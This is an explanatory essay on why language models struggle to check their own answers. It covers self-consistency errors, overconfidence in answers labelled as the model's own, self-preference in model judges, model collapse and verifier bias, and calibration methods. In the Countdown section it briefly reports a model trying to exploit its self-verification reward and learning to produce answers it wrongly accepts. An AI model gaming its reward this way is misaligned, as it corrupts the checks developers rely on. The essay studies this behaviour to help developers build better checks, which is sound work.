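Agreement among a model's repeated answers is worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, almost by definition, because every such error has full agreement and some right answers don't. The model's own verdict helps a little in detecting these errors. The two classifiers help more, but they learned from answers with trusted labels, so they aren't pure self-checks.

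A second model helps because it makes partly different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But the two models' errors aren't necessarily independent. Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which pairs of models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

Reasoning at length makes errors rarer but harder to notice. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests each of two Qwen3 models with and without a written chain of reasoning, so the parameters stay the same. It measures the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If five of eight samples are wrong, three giving 12 and two giving 15, then 4 of the 10 possible pairs of wrong answers match, or 40%.

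Turning on reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the larger model on a set of mathematics problems. But it also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting recovered a similar share of the remaining errors on those problems with or without reasoning.

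A model's certainty about each sample doesn't correct the errors of majority voting either. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B on each GPQA Diamond question and compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next-best letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable. Across different questions, such extreme certainty was somewhat more common in right samples than in wrong ones, so it gave a weak hint about which questions the model tended to get wrong. But there was no clear difference among samples for the same question, so certainty didn't detectably help in choosing among them. This result comes from a single small model.

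A model that reasons before answering a multiple-choice question picks its answer after writing a chain of reasoning that leads to it. Its certainty about the answer is therefore conditional on text it wrote itself.

### The prize-or-frog game

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how a model can mistake its own output for evidence. In its example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

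Write θ for the box with the prize and *a* for the box someone opens. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it can work out where the prize is with Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicts what happened:

P(θ = 1 | *a* = 1) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the chance that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and the 0 is the chance that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The model is right to be certain, because this expert never opens the wrong box.

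Next, the model chooses a box in place of the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice and picks one at random. If it picks box 1 and then treats this choice like the expert's, the same calculation gives a 100% probability that the prize is in box 1. It will predict a prize every time, but half the time the box will contain a frog.

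The calculation goes wrong because the model's choice had no connection to the prize. The correction is to treat the choice as an intervention, written do(*a*), meaning that something outside the recorded process set its value. The model picks box 1 with some probability *q* that is the same wherever the prize is, so

P(θ = 1 | do(*a* = 1)) = (*q* × ½) ÷ (*q* × ½ + *q* × ½) = ½

The model is now as uncertain after choosing as it was before. It can still learn from what it finds in the box. Writing *o* for that observation and ∝ for "in proportion to", the two ways of updating are

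- own choice as evidence: P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)
- own choice as intervention: P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

They differ only in the middle factor, P(*a* | θ), which is the false evidence.

A second example shows how strong that factor can be. A player repeatedly pulls one of five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert pulls the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitating the expert starts with a 20% probability that lever 3 is the best. It pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own pull as evidence, its probability for lever 3 rises to 33%. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each method. The model settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs when it counted its own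 pulls as evidence, but found the best lever in all three when it treated them as interventions.

### Where the argument applies to language models

Language models learn mostly from text by people who knew things the text doesn't explain. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked about a research paper, doesn't know who wrote it, and guesses "Maxwell". In human writing, a sentence naming Maxwell as the author is good evidence that Maxwell is the author. The model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence and builds the rest of its answer on it.

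The argument covers any text the model continues from, such as its chain of reasoning, an earlier answer in the same conversation, or the feedback it wrote in Huang and colleagues' revision loops. It doesn't cover fresh samples drawn from the question alone. The distribution those samples share is enough to explain any agreement between them. Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to training. If a model's own text enters its next round of training data without being marked as such, training on it can only confirm the model's existing errors.

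The model's own guess doesn't act as false evidence when the prompt contains all the relevant information. If the prompt includes the paper's title page, for example, the model can read the author's name there, and its guess adds nothing. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical cases. They expect it to be large when the prompt is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

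Training can also remove this kind of delusion. Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates it. A model that opens boxes itself and finds a frog half the time will learn that its own choices don't predict what is inside. A model retrained on its choices alone would not learn this, because its training data would not include what the boxes contained. Many current models have had training with feedback on their own outputs, so we can't determine from the theory how much of the delusion remains in any of them.

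### Answers labelled as the model's own

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own message than when it appears in the user's. The chat format marks who wrote each message, so a model could in principle learn to discount its own. The experiment covered six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question in the MMLU exam, the researchers placed each of the four options in either the model's message or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

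The study measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to "true", a percentage it stated, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". On all three measures, models were more confident in their "own" answer, by 16, 18 and 27 percentage points on average. The difference varied widely between models. On the seven-step scale, it was 46 points for Qwen3-30B and less than 3 for Llama 3.1-70B. The average difference was 10 to 20 points on school mathematics and 8 to 11 on questions about common misconceptions. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed differences of 8 to 22 points on MMLU.

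Better answers can't explain the gap, because both versions contained the same answer. On MMLU, the model hadn't chosen most of the answers that the format attributed to it. However, part of the difference may come from the wording, since for the two kinds of stated confidence, one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The prize-or-frog argument doesn't predict this bias, because it concerns a model that treats its own text like anyone else's, so the bias adds to the effect that the argument describes.

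The proposed fix, which requires no training, is to put the model's answer in the user's message before asking for confidence. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, averaged over the six models, with the original base models for comparison.

| Measure of confidence | Own answer | Presented as user's | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
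| Seven-step scale | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The models remained overconfident even when the answers were in the user's message. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences a model gives them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the totals were 198% to 315% for answers in the model's message and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's.

A lower ECE also doesn't show that the models got better at recognising errors. Three of every four answers in this test are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence on all answers will reduce ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't report how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The fix is an easy way to remove an inflated term, but it will probably do little for a user who relies on that ranking.

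### Self-preference or a better answer

Developers also use language models as judges, to grade answers or choose between them. A judge that gives its own answers higher marks than other models' answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by subtracting a trusted mark from the judge's mark. If a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 and the trusted mark is also 8, there is no bias, however low it marks other models' answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes a similar comparison using an independent judge, with a regression to account for some judges being stricter.

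Hard questions also make a model look more biased toward its own answers than it is. A model that gets a question wrong will often fail to recognize the right answer when comparing it with a wrong one, whoever wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as self-preference only how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answers than those of an equally able model. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one in 40 of 100 cases, and the other model's wrong answer in 35. Self-preference then accounts for five cases, and the other 35 come from the judge not knowing the answer.

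Models' true bias toward their own outputs may depend largely on whether those outputs are labelled as theirs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models grade selections in a task without correct answers. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small bias against their own selections remained after corrections for quality and strictness. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. This fits the results on MMLU and suggests that hiding authorship removes much of the bias.

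Hiding from a model that it wrote an answer doesn't give it the knowledge it needs to check that answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes an earlier finding that model judges without a reference answer agree with human experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered correctly themselves. This limitation is worst when a model grades its own work, because the errors it most needs to catch are on questions it couldn't answer correctly.

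### When a self-check helps

Models do have usable information about their errors. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) drew eight solutions to each problem and kept the one that the same model rated most likely to be correct. Compared with a single answer built from the most probable tokens, this raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 84.2% to 89.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B's on hard competition problems from 45.4% to 55.0%. The gain on graduate-level science was only two to four points. In every case, the result was within about a point of a plain majority vote, so the model's ratings were useful but added little beyond voting.

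Weighting votes by confidence doesn't seem to help. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this on eight models and five question sets, and none beat the plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted vote changed the outcome in only 1.5% of cases. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a high answer probability, one of the confidence measures, was associated with right answers when reasoning was off but with wrong answers when it was on.

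A self-check is most likely to catch an error when checking is a different and easier task than answering. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 takes a long series of trial divisions, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A model that makes a slip in the search may well get the multiplication right. Checking whether Maxwell wrote a paper is no easier than answering, because the check depends on the same missing fact.

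These checks also work better on questions that the model mostly gets right. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that the probability of a sampled answer tracked its correctness more closely on those questions. But a developer needs the check most on questions that the model often gets wrong.

A failed self-check is more informative than a passed one. If a model lists a property of something and later denies that property, at least one of the two statements is wrong, and this is clear even without knowing the true answer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how often models' evaluations agreed with what they had generated. Gemini 3 and GPT-4o agreed with themselves almost perfectly on several tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with itself much less often on closely related ones. When a model agrees with itself almost perfectly, a self-check finds few contradictions,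 even though the answers may still be wrong.

Acting on a self-check is riskier than flagging an answer for review. When a model revises its answers without outside feedback, it repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × repair rate) − (share right × spoiling rate)

A model that repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones would gain 10 points from revision if it started at 50% accuracy. If it started at 80%, it would lose 2 points, because it would have more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. At 80% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than four times the spoiling rate for revision to raise accuracy. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, Llama-2's accuracy dropped over repeated revisions with basic prompting. A developer can find out whether revision helps a model only by having it revise answers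 to questions whose true answers are already known.

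## What an outside check adds, and how much of it is needed

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a developer's check passes 95% of right answers. The value of a pass depends on how many of the 30 wrong answers also pass.

| Wrong answers that pass | Right, among answers that pass | Right, among answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 73% | 37% |
| 50% | 82% | 19% |
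| 5% | 98% | 11% |

Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of being right after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of right answers ÷ pass rate of wrong answers)

If 95% of correct answers pass a check, a correct answer is about 1.2 times as likely to pass as a wrong one when 80% of wrong answers pass, and 19 times as likely when 5% do. Philosophers of science use the term "severe testing" for the idea that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. If a model always repeats itself, its samples are equally likely to agree whether its answer is right or wrong.

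Weak checks can add up if their mistakes are independent. About 17 independent checks that each pass 80% of wrong answers would match a single check that passes 5%, although a right answer would pass all 17 only 42% of the time. Running the same check 17 times adds nothing if its mistakes repeat, and a faulty program that passes a fixed set of tests once will usually pass them again.

Measuring how often a check passes wrong answers requires quite a few answers that are known to be wrong. If 20 known errors all fail the check, it could still plausibly pass as many as 14% of errors. At that rate, a pass would justify 94% confidence rather than 98%.

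In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how much a perfect check could add to a model's own judgement. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, and counted answers within 1% of the true value as right. The model was right 20.2% of the time when it chose the most probable token at each step. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate with the highest probability was right in only 19.2%. The model could often produce a right answer without giving it the highest probability. Huang, Block and colleagues had more success choosing answers by probability on language tasks, so the value of an outside check varies with the task.

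### Removing only the wrong votes

An outside check can help even if it never supplies a right answer. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the roughly 17,000 DAPO mathematics problems in three ways. The first rewarded the true answer, and the second rewarded the majority vote. The third also rewarded the majority vote but gave a problem zero weight if the vote didn't match the true answer, so the model learned only from correct votes.

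Training on all the votes produced the usual early gains and later collapse, while performance stayed stable when the wrong votes were masked. In the unmasked runs, the votes used as labels became steadily less accurate before the collapse. Phi4-mini-instruct, a model from another family, showed a similar pattern, and so did training on logic puzzles.

The masked models never received the right answer to a problem on which their vote was wrong. One yes-or-no verdict per problem was enough to prevent the collapse. But the researchers needed the true answers to produce those verdicts, so although the experiment identifies the cause of the collapse, it doesn't show how to prevent it without those answers.

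The result seems to conflict with *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, which found that the errors in majority votes largely cancel out. But those runs lasted 20 steps, while Wang and colleagues made two passes through the problems, or more than 500 steps. A slight shared tendency in the errors may hardly matter over 20 steps but build up over 500.

### Choosing which answers to label

If true answers are expensive, a developer needs to know which ones are worth buying. Wang and colleagues measure this by how much a true answer would change the training signal. Their training method gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable. The corrective advantage gap is the distance between the advantages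 under the true answer and those under the vote:

gap = √( Σ (advantage under true answer − advantage under vote)² )

The table works this out for eight responses to one question, five of which give 12.

| Other three responses | True answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15 | 12 | 0 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 15, 16, 17 | 15 | 4.88 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 5.66 |

If the majority vote is right, obtaining the true answer changes nothing. If no response is right, the true answer cancels a harmful update but gives the model nothing to reinforce. The true answer changes the update most when a substantial share of responses are right but a wrong answer wins the vote. In the last row, each wrong response has an advantage of +0.77 when it should have −0.77, and each right response has −1.29 when it should have +1.29. In the simplest case the researchers' theory covers, the resulting update is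 in exactly the opposite direction to the correct one.

Computing the gap requires the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. It uses two small neural networks, whose inputs include the model's internal state, the spread of its answers and the length of its responses. One network estimates whether the vote is right. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimated reliability, which cover 10% of the mathematics problems for the smallest model and 25% for the others. Among these, it gives less weight to the less reliable votes. The other network predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE obtains true answers where the predicted gap is largest, for up to 20% of all problems, and drops the rest from training. The true answers also train both networks, so CARE's reliability estimates depend partly on outside information.

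The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Providing true answers for a random fifth of the problems gave no clear benefit, because training on wrong votes for the other problems still harmed the model. Training on the labelled fifth alone worked better than also training on votes for the rest. A developer who can label only a fifth of the data, and has no good way to tell which votes are reliable, may therefore do better to discard the unlabelled problems.

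CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between training on votes and training on all the true answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did as well with true answers for 40% of the problems as with true answers for all of them. It needed only 20% on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. With that 20%, it scored 21.0% on the puzzles, compared with 20.9% when trained on all the true answers and 3.6% when trained on votes alone. CARE kept none of the votes in that run, so every label came from outside.

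These percentages don't give a general rule for how many labels a developer needs. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics and logic, where answers are easy to compare. The researchers also aimed for the best version of each model reached during training, and finding that version requires a separate labelled test set.

They also did not measure calibration, and true labels don't guarantee that a model will be well calibrated. The model that Sumit and colleagues trained with reference answers ended up underconfident. Rewards that count only correctness can also make a model overconfident.

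### When checking is easier than solving

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Making 107 from 4, 7 and 25 takes some searching, but checking 4 × 25 + 7 takes one multiplication and one addition. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* uses the game to test whether a model can supply its own reward when checking is this easy. The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. After a model wrote an expression, they prompted it again to check the numbers and the result and answer true or false.

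The reward appears to have come from the model's own verdict, although one sentence in the paper mentions an exact scoring program, which could suggest that the program supplied it. The researchers call the model's verdict the reward used in training, and they track the true success rate separately. They also describe the model trying to exploit its verifier, which makes sense only if the verdict determined the reward.

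Self-verification worked much better than a reward for low entropy. Around step 200, the model's verdicts on its own answers became less accurate, which the researchers attribute to attempted exploitation of the reward. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising.

A match rate above 50% is weak evidence by itself. If 60% of the expressions are right, a verifier that passes everything matches the truth 60% of the time without catching a single error. The rising share of solved puzzles is better evidence that the verdicts were useful.

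The check also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% accuracy and reached more than 80%. It improved with either of two verification prompts, while the base model improved with only one.

Self-verification is only partly an external reward, although the paper classes it as one. The arithmetic has a definite result that doesn't depend on the model, and the prompt contains everything needed to work it out. But training changes the same parameters that produce the verdict, so the model can learn to produce expressions that it wrongly accepts.

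For Countdown, a short program can check every expression exactly. Some harder tasks also have outside checks. Finding an antiderivative can be difficult, but a computer can test a proposed one numerically at sample points. The proof checker Lean may need only seconds to verify a proof that takes a mathematician years to find. Such checks stay equally reliable as the model improves. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* gives this as the main reason to expect more from them than from self-rewards. Some can still pass wrong answers, though, because a program's tests can miss errors.

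Many questions have no such procedure. The paper also suggests using existing text as the check, by hiding the next words of a document and rewarding the model for predicting them. The text comes from outside the model, and no one has to label it. But a correct prediction shows only that the model matched the document, which may be wrong.

### Imperfect verifiers

Most checks on open-ended work are sometimes wrong, whether a person or another model does the checking. Training can overcome these errors if they cancel out, but not otherwise.

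Feng and colleagues analysed a case in which they do. A classifier learns yes-or-no answers from labels that another model generated, after a verifier has discarded some of them. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes as accurate as possible if the share of wrong labels before checking is below

1 ÷ (1 + pass rate of wrong labels ÷ pass rate of right labels)

The model learns the exact opposite of the truth when wrong labels outnumber right ones among those that pass the check. Without a check, this happens once more than 50% of the labels are wrong. A check that passes 95% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones raises this threshold to 54%, and one that passes 95% of right labels but only 5% of wrong ones raises it to 95%.

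An imperfect check can therefore be good enough for training even if passing it is weak evidence that any single answer is correct. But the result concerns accuracy, not confidence, and it holds only with far more data than any real project has. It also treats the generated data as ordinary examples with some wrong labels. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that this ignores how a generating model's errors depend on the inputs.

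Yi and colleagues studied what happens when the verifier's errors all lean the same way and training goes through many rounds. A model fits a straight-line relationship, generates new data from the fit, and discards the points that a verifier rejects. It then fits the line again to the points that remain. Write *x* for the inputs, *y* for the generated output and θ_c for the coefficients at the centre of the verifier's beliefs. The verifier accepts a point if

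|*y* − *x* · θ_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ_c

where *r* sets how far from the centre the verifier still accepts data, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The verifier never reveals θ_c and gives only a yes or a no. Even so, the accepted points pull each new fit towards θ_c.

In an invented example, the true slope is 2.0 and the verifier's estimate centres on 2.2. A model that starts at 2.6, because it had little real data, will move towards 2.2, and its error will shrink from 0.6 to 0.2. A model that starts at 1.7 will improve until it reaches 2.0, then get worse as it continues to 2.2. One that starts at 2.1 will get worse from the beginning. In the last two cases, the verifier accepts a growing share of the model's output as the slope approaches 2.2, so the model will seem to be improving to a developer who tracks only the pass rate, even while it gets worse.

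Yi and colleagues prove that repeated training converges on the centre of the verifier's beliefs. A stricter verifier changes how fast training converges but not the point it converges to. In the short run, filtering can help because it reduces the random error from a small real dataset by more than the bias it adds. Once the random error is small, only the verifier's bias remains, and further rounds can't remove it.

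The researchers also tested the idea on an image generator that started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on output filtered by a verifier, it produced clear digits that looked similar to those from a model trained on 60,000 real pictures. Without the filter, the images degraded badly. The verifier supplied information that the 500 pictures lacked, so the experiment doesn't show a model improving on its own.

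A more capable model can be a worse verifier. When Feng and colleagues trained on news summaries written by the language model Llama-2, selecting the summaries with the stronger Llama-3 gave worse results than letting Llama-2 select its own. They attribute this to how well each model separated good summaries from bad ones in that collection, which general ability scores don't measure. Self-selection can therefore beat selection by another model, at least when neither has access to the truth.

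### Real data as an anchor

Keeping the original data in the training set is another way to limit the damage. Much of the early work on model collapse assumed that each round's generated data would replace all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the generated data to the earlier data. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, starting each new model from scratch. The models' log loss on test stories rose from round to round when the data were replaced, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

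The larger training sets don't explain the difference. In another test, the researchers discarded the old data but generated enough new text to match the size of the accumulated sets. The models still got worse, although more slowly.

A calculation for linear regression shows why the original data matter. Every round of fitting adds some random error. If the squared error of the first fit counts as 1, the error after *n* rounds grows roughly as follows:

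- replacement: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = *n*
- replacement with ever more generated data: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*
- accumulation: at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

After 100 rounds, the sums are 100, about 5.2 and about 1.6. The last sum stays below 1.65 no matter how many rounds follow. Under accumulation, the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set at that point, so their random error moves the fit only 1/*i* as far, and the square of that movement is 1/*i*² as large.

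Accumulation also kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. It worked less well for images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

The "real" stories in the language experiment were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could still serve as an anchor because they came from outside the loop and stayed the same from round to round. But keeping them does not add new information or correct error bars calculated as if generated examples were real.

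New real data can do more than limit the damage, as Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They continued training two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, for three rounds. In each round, the current model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them. It generated some of the text without a prompt and some from the first 3 or 64 tokens of an original document.

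Every version ended with a lower average score on six benchmarks than it began with. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 59.9% to between 58.4% and 59.0%, and the larger model fell from 65.3% to between 63.1% and 63.6%. Both models also became worse at predicting their original training text. Using the smaller model's own probabilities to filter one round of its output produced no gain either.

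To rule out a fault in the training settings, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text from the collection that OLMo-2's developers had prepared for its next stage of training. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6%, compared with 59.7% after one round on its own text. The larger model's average stayed at 65.3%, whereas it fell to 64.5% after one round on its own text.

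Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training succeeds, the gains probably come from information that people supply, such as carefully written prompts, relevant tasks and quality filters. They infer this from the failure of the simple method. They did not add these one at a time to see which turned the loss into a gain.

The programming experiment by Zhang, Bai and colleagues is hard to explain this way. Their models improved by training on their own barely filtered solutions, and people supplied only the programming problems and the sampling settings. Better access to knowledge the models already had seems a more natural explanation for that gain. Both explanations may be right in their own settings, since one study trained models on general text and the other on a single kind of task.

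### Learning to act from a fixed record

Real data can correct a model only on the questions that data covers. Researchers encountered this limit earlier in reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, where a system learns to act from a record of past actions and can't try any of its own.

Many such systems estimate the value of each available action, meaning the total reward that should follow from it. To value an action, they add the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next:

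value of action = reward + γ × (highest estimated value among the next actions)

where γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The trouble comes from taking the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The individual estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. The coin bets had the same fault, because the data that selected the favourite also set its estimated value.

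The overestimate then spreads to earlier actions, whose values depend on it. If taking the maximum adds 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.9, the error in each value settles at 0.9, nine times the amount added at each step, because 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

A system that can act gets an outside check when it tries an action it overrates. The reward is lower than it predicted, so it lowers its estimate. A system limited to a fixed dataset may have no record of that action, so nothing lowers the estimate, and the system can end up preferring actions because the dataset contains so little about them.

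One remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to value it. In the ten-action example, the second estimate of the chosen action averages 0, which is the correct value. This works only if the errors in the two sets are independent. If both sets were learned from data with the same gap, they can contain the same mistake.

In 2021, Georg Ostrovski and colleagues ran a "tandem" experiment to study how much choosing its own actions helps a neural network learn. Two networks learned to play video games from the same stream of experience, but only one of them chose the moves. The passive network generally played much worse than the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the combination of a neural network, which extends what it learns to situations it hasn't seen, and data whose distribution the learner can't influence.

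The active learner's mistakes changed the data it received next, so it trained on the results of its own errors. The passive learner trained on the results of another network's errors, which were often different from its own. So a dataset can be entirely real and still lack the examples that would expose a particular model's mistakes. For a language model, those examples are trusted verdicts on its own answers, especially its confident wrong ones.

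## Methods that correct a model's confidence

Developers can use trusted verdicts on a model's own answers to correct its confidence as well as its mistakes. They can correct confidence after training, by lowering the finished model's confidence, or during training, by rewarding the model for giving its actual chance of being right. Adjusting a finished model takes little compute and doesn't change its answers. Training can also improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it sometimes reduces accuracy.

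### Rescaling after training

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a number *T* before they become probabilities, and a higher *T* lowers confidence. If two options score 2 and 0, the model is 88% confident in the first at *T* = 1 and 73% confident at *T* = 2. To choose *T*, a developer finds the value that gives the lowest log loss on questions that have trusted answers and played no part in training. Suppose the model produces scores of 2 and 0 on each of 100 questions and gets 73 right. The log loss is 0.67 at *T* = 1, 0.58 at *T* = 2 and 0.61 at *T* = 4, so a temperature of 2 is about right.

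Fitting one number, such as a temperature, doesn't take many labels. Sumit and colleagues used 300 exam questions to fit a temperature for Qwen3-1.7B, and the model's ECE on 300 other questions was 0.074, compared with 0.391 for its raw confidence on all 600. But the fit can be no better than the estimate of accuracy it relies on. If a model is right 57% of the time, its accuracy measured on 300 questions is typically off by about 3 percentage points, and on 14 questions by about 13. Khan and Misri had 14 questions available for the temperature correction in their smallest dataset.

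A temperature fitted once becomes inaccurate if training continues, because training changes the raw scores. Suppose more training doubles the difference between the two scores, from 2 to 4, while the model still gets 73% of its answers right. The old temperature of 2 now gives 88% confidence, and a temperature of 4 is needed to bring it back to 73%.

Sumit and colleagues compared a temperature fitted before self-training with one refitted on labels after five rounds. In their standard loop, the old temperature did almost as well, with an ECE of 0.090 against 0.089. It did much worse where training had shifted the model's confidence further. With the focal loss, which gives less weight to confident tokens, the ECE was 0.147 with the old temperature and 0.091 with the new one. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers, the figures were 0.247 and 0.059.

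### When to recalibrate

Huang and colleagues faced the same timing problem with models that repeatedly revise their own answers. They used a more elaborate form of temperature scaling, in which a small neural network predicts the temperature from the model's internal features, so that different kinds of questions can have different temperatures. They compared calibrating once before the revisions, once after them, and after every round.

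Calibrating once at the end gave a much lower ECE than either of the other two schedules, both of which left Llama-2 with a higher ECE than no calibration. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues call calibration at every round the most effective, but their results and conclusion favour calibrating at the end.

Early calibration fails because each later revision changes the confidence that the temperature was meant to correct. The poor result for calibrating at every round is harder to explain, because that schedule also ends with a calibration. Huang and colleagues suggest that the revisions between calibrations dilute their effect. With only two models and one exam, this is weak evidence against recalibrating often, but it supports recalibrating the final version of a model before relying on its confidence.

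The schedules also affected accuracy. The DeepSeek model improved steadily when calibration came first, and Llama-2 did best with calibration at every round, although its accuracy still declined. Since rescaling doesn't change which answer a model prefers, any real effect on accuracy presumably came through the text the models generated between rounds.

### Recalibration without labels

Refitting a temperature on labels requires trusted answers. Luo and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for fine-tuned models that doesn't need them. Sumit and colleagues describe it as choosing the temperature that aligns the model's predictions with those of the original pretrained model. They tested a simpler, related method called entropy matching. They calibrated the starting model with labels and recorded its average entropy on the exam questions. After each round of self-training, they chose the temperature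 that gave the new model the same average entropy on those questions, which required no further labels.

Entropy matching worked nearly as well as refitting on labels. For the focal loss, it lowered the ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 achieved with labels. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the ECE from 0.247 to 0.057. For every training method tested on the smaller model except label smoothing, the ECE without labels was within 0.010 of the ECE with them. Label smoothing, which trains a model to give the target answer slightly less than full probability, had an ECE of 0.102 without labels and 0.081 with them. This larger gap is plausibly because label smoothing changes the shape of the output distribution as well as its temperature.

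Entropy matching assumes that the starting model was calibrated and that accuracy hasn't changed since. In the two-option example, a calibrated confidence of 73% has an entropy of 0.58. If training doubles the scores, matching the entropy gives a temperature of 4 and restores the 73% confidence, which is correct only if the model still gets 73% of its answers right. If training had raised accuracy to 88%, the model would end up 15 points underconfident. If the starting model had been 88% confident with 73% accuracy, entropy matching would preserve its overconfidence. Accuracy hardly moved in Sumit and colleagues' main experiments, so they don't show how well the method works on a model that is learning.

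### Rewards for correctness alone

Reinforcement learning for mathematics and code usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that answers "I don't know" gets 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead received −1 and abstaining still received 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right would average *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is better than abstaining only when *p* is above 50%.

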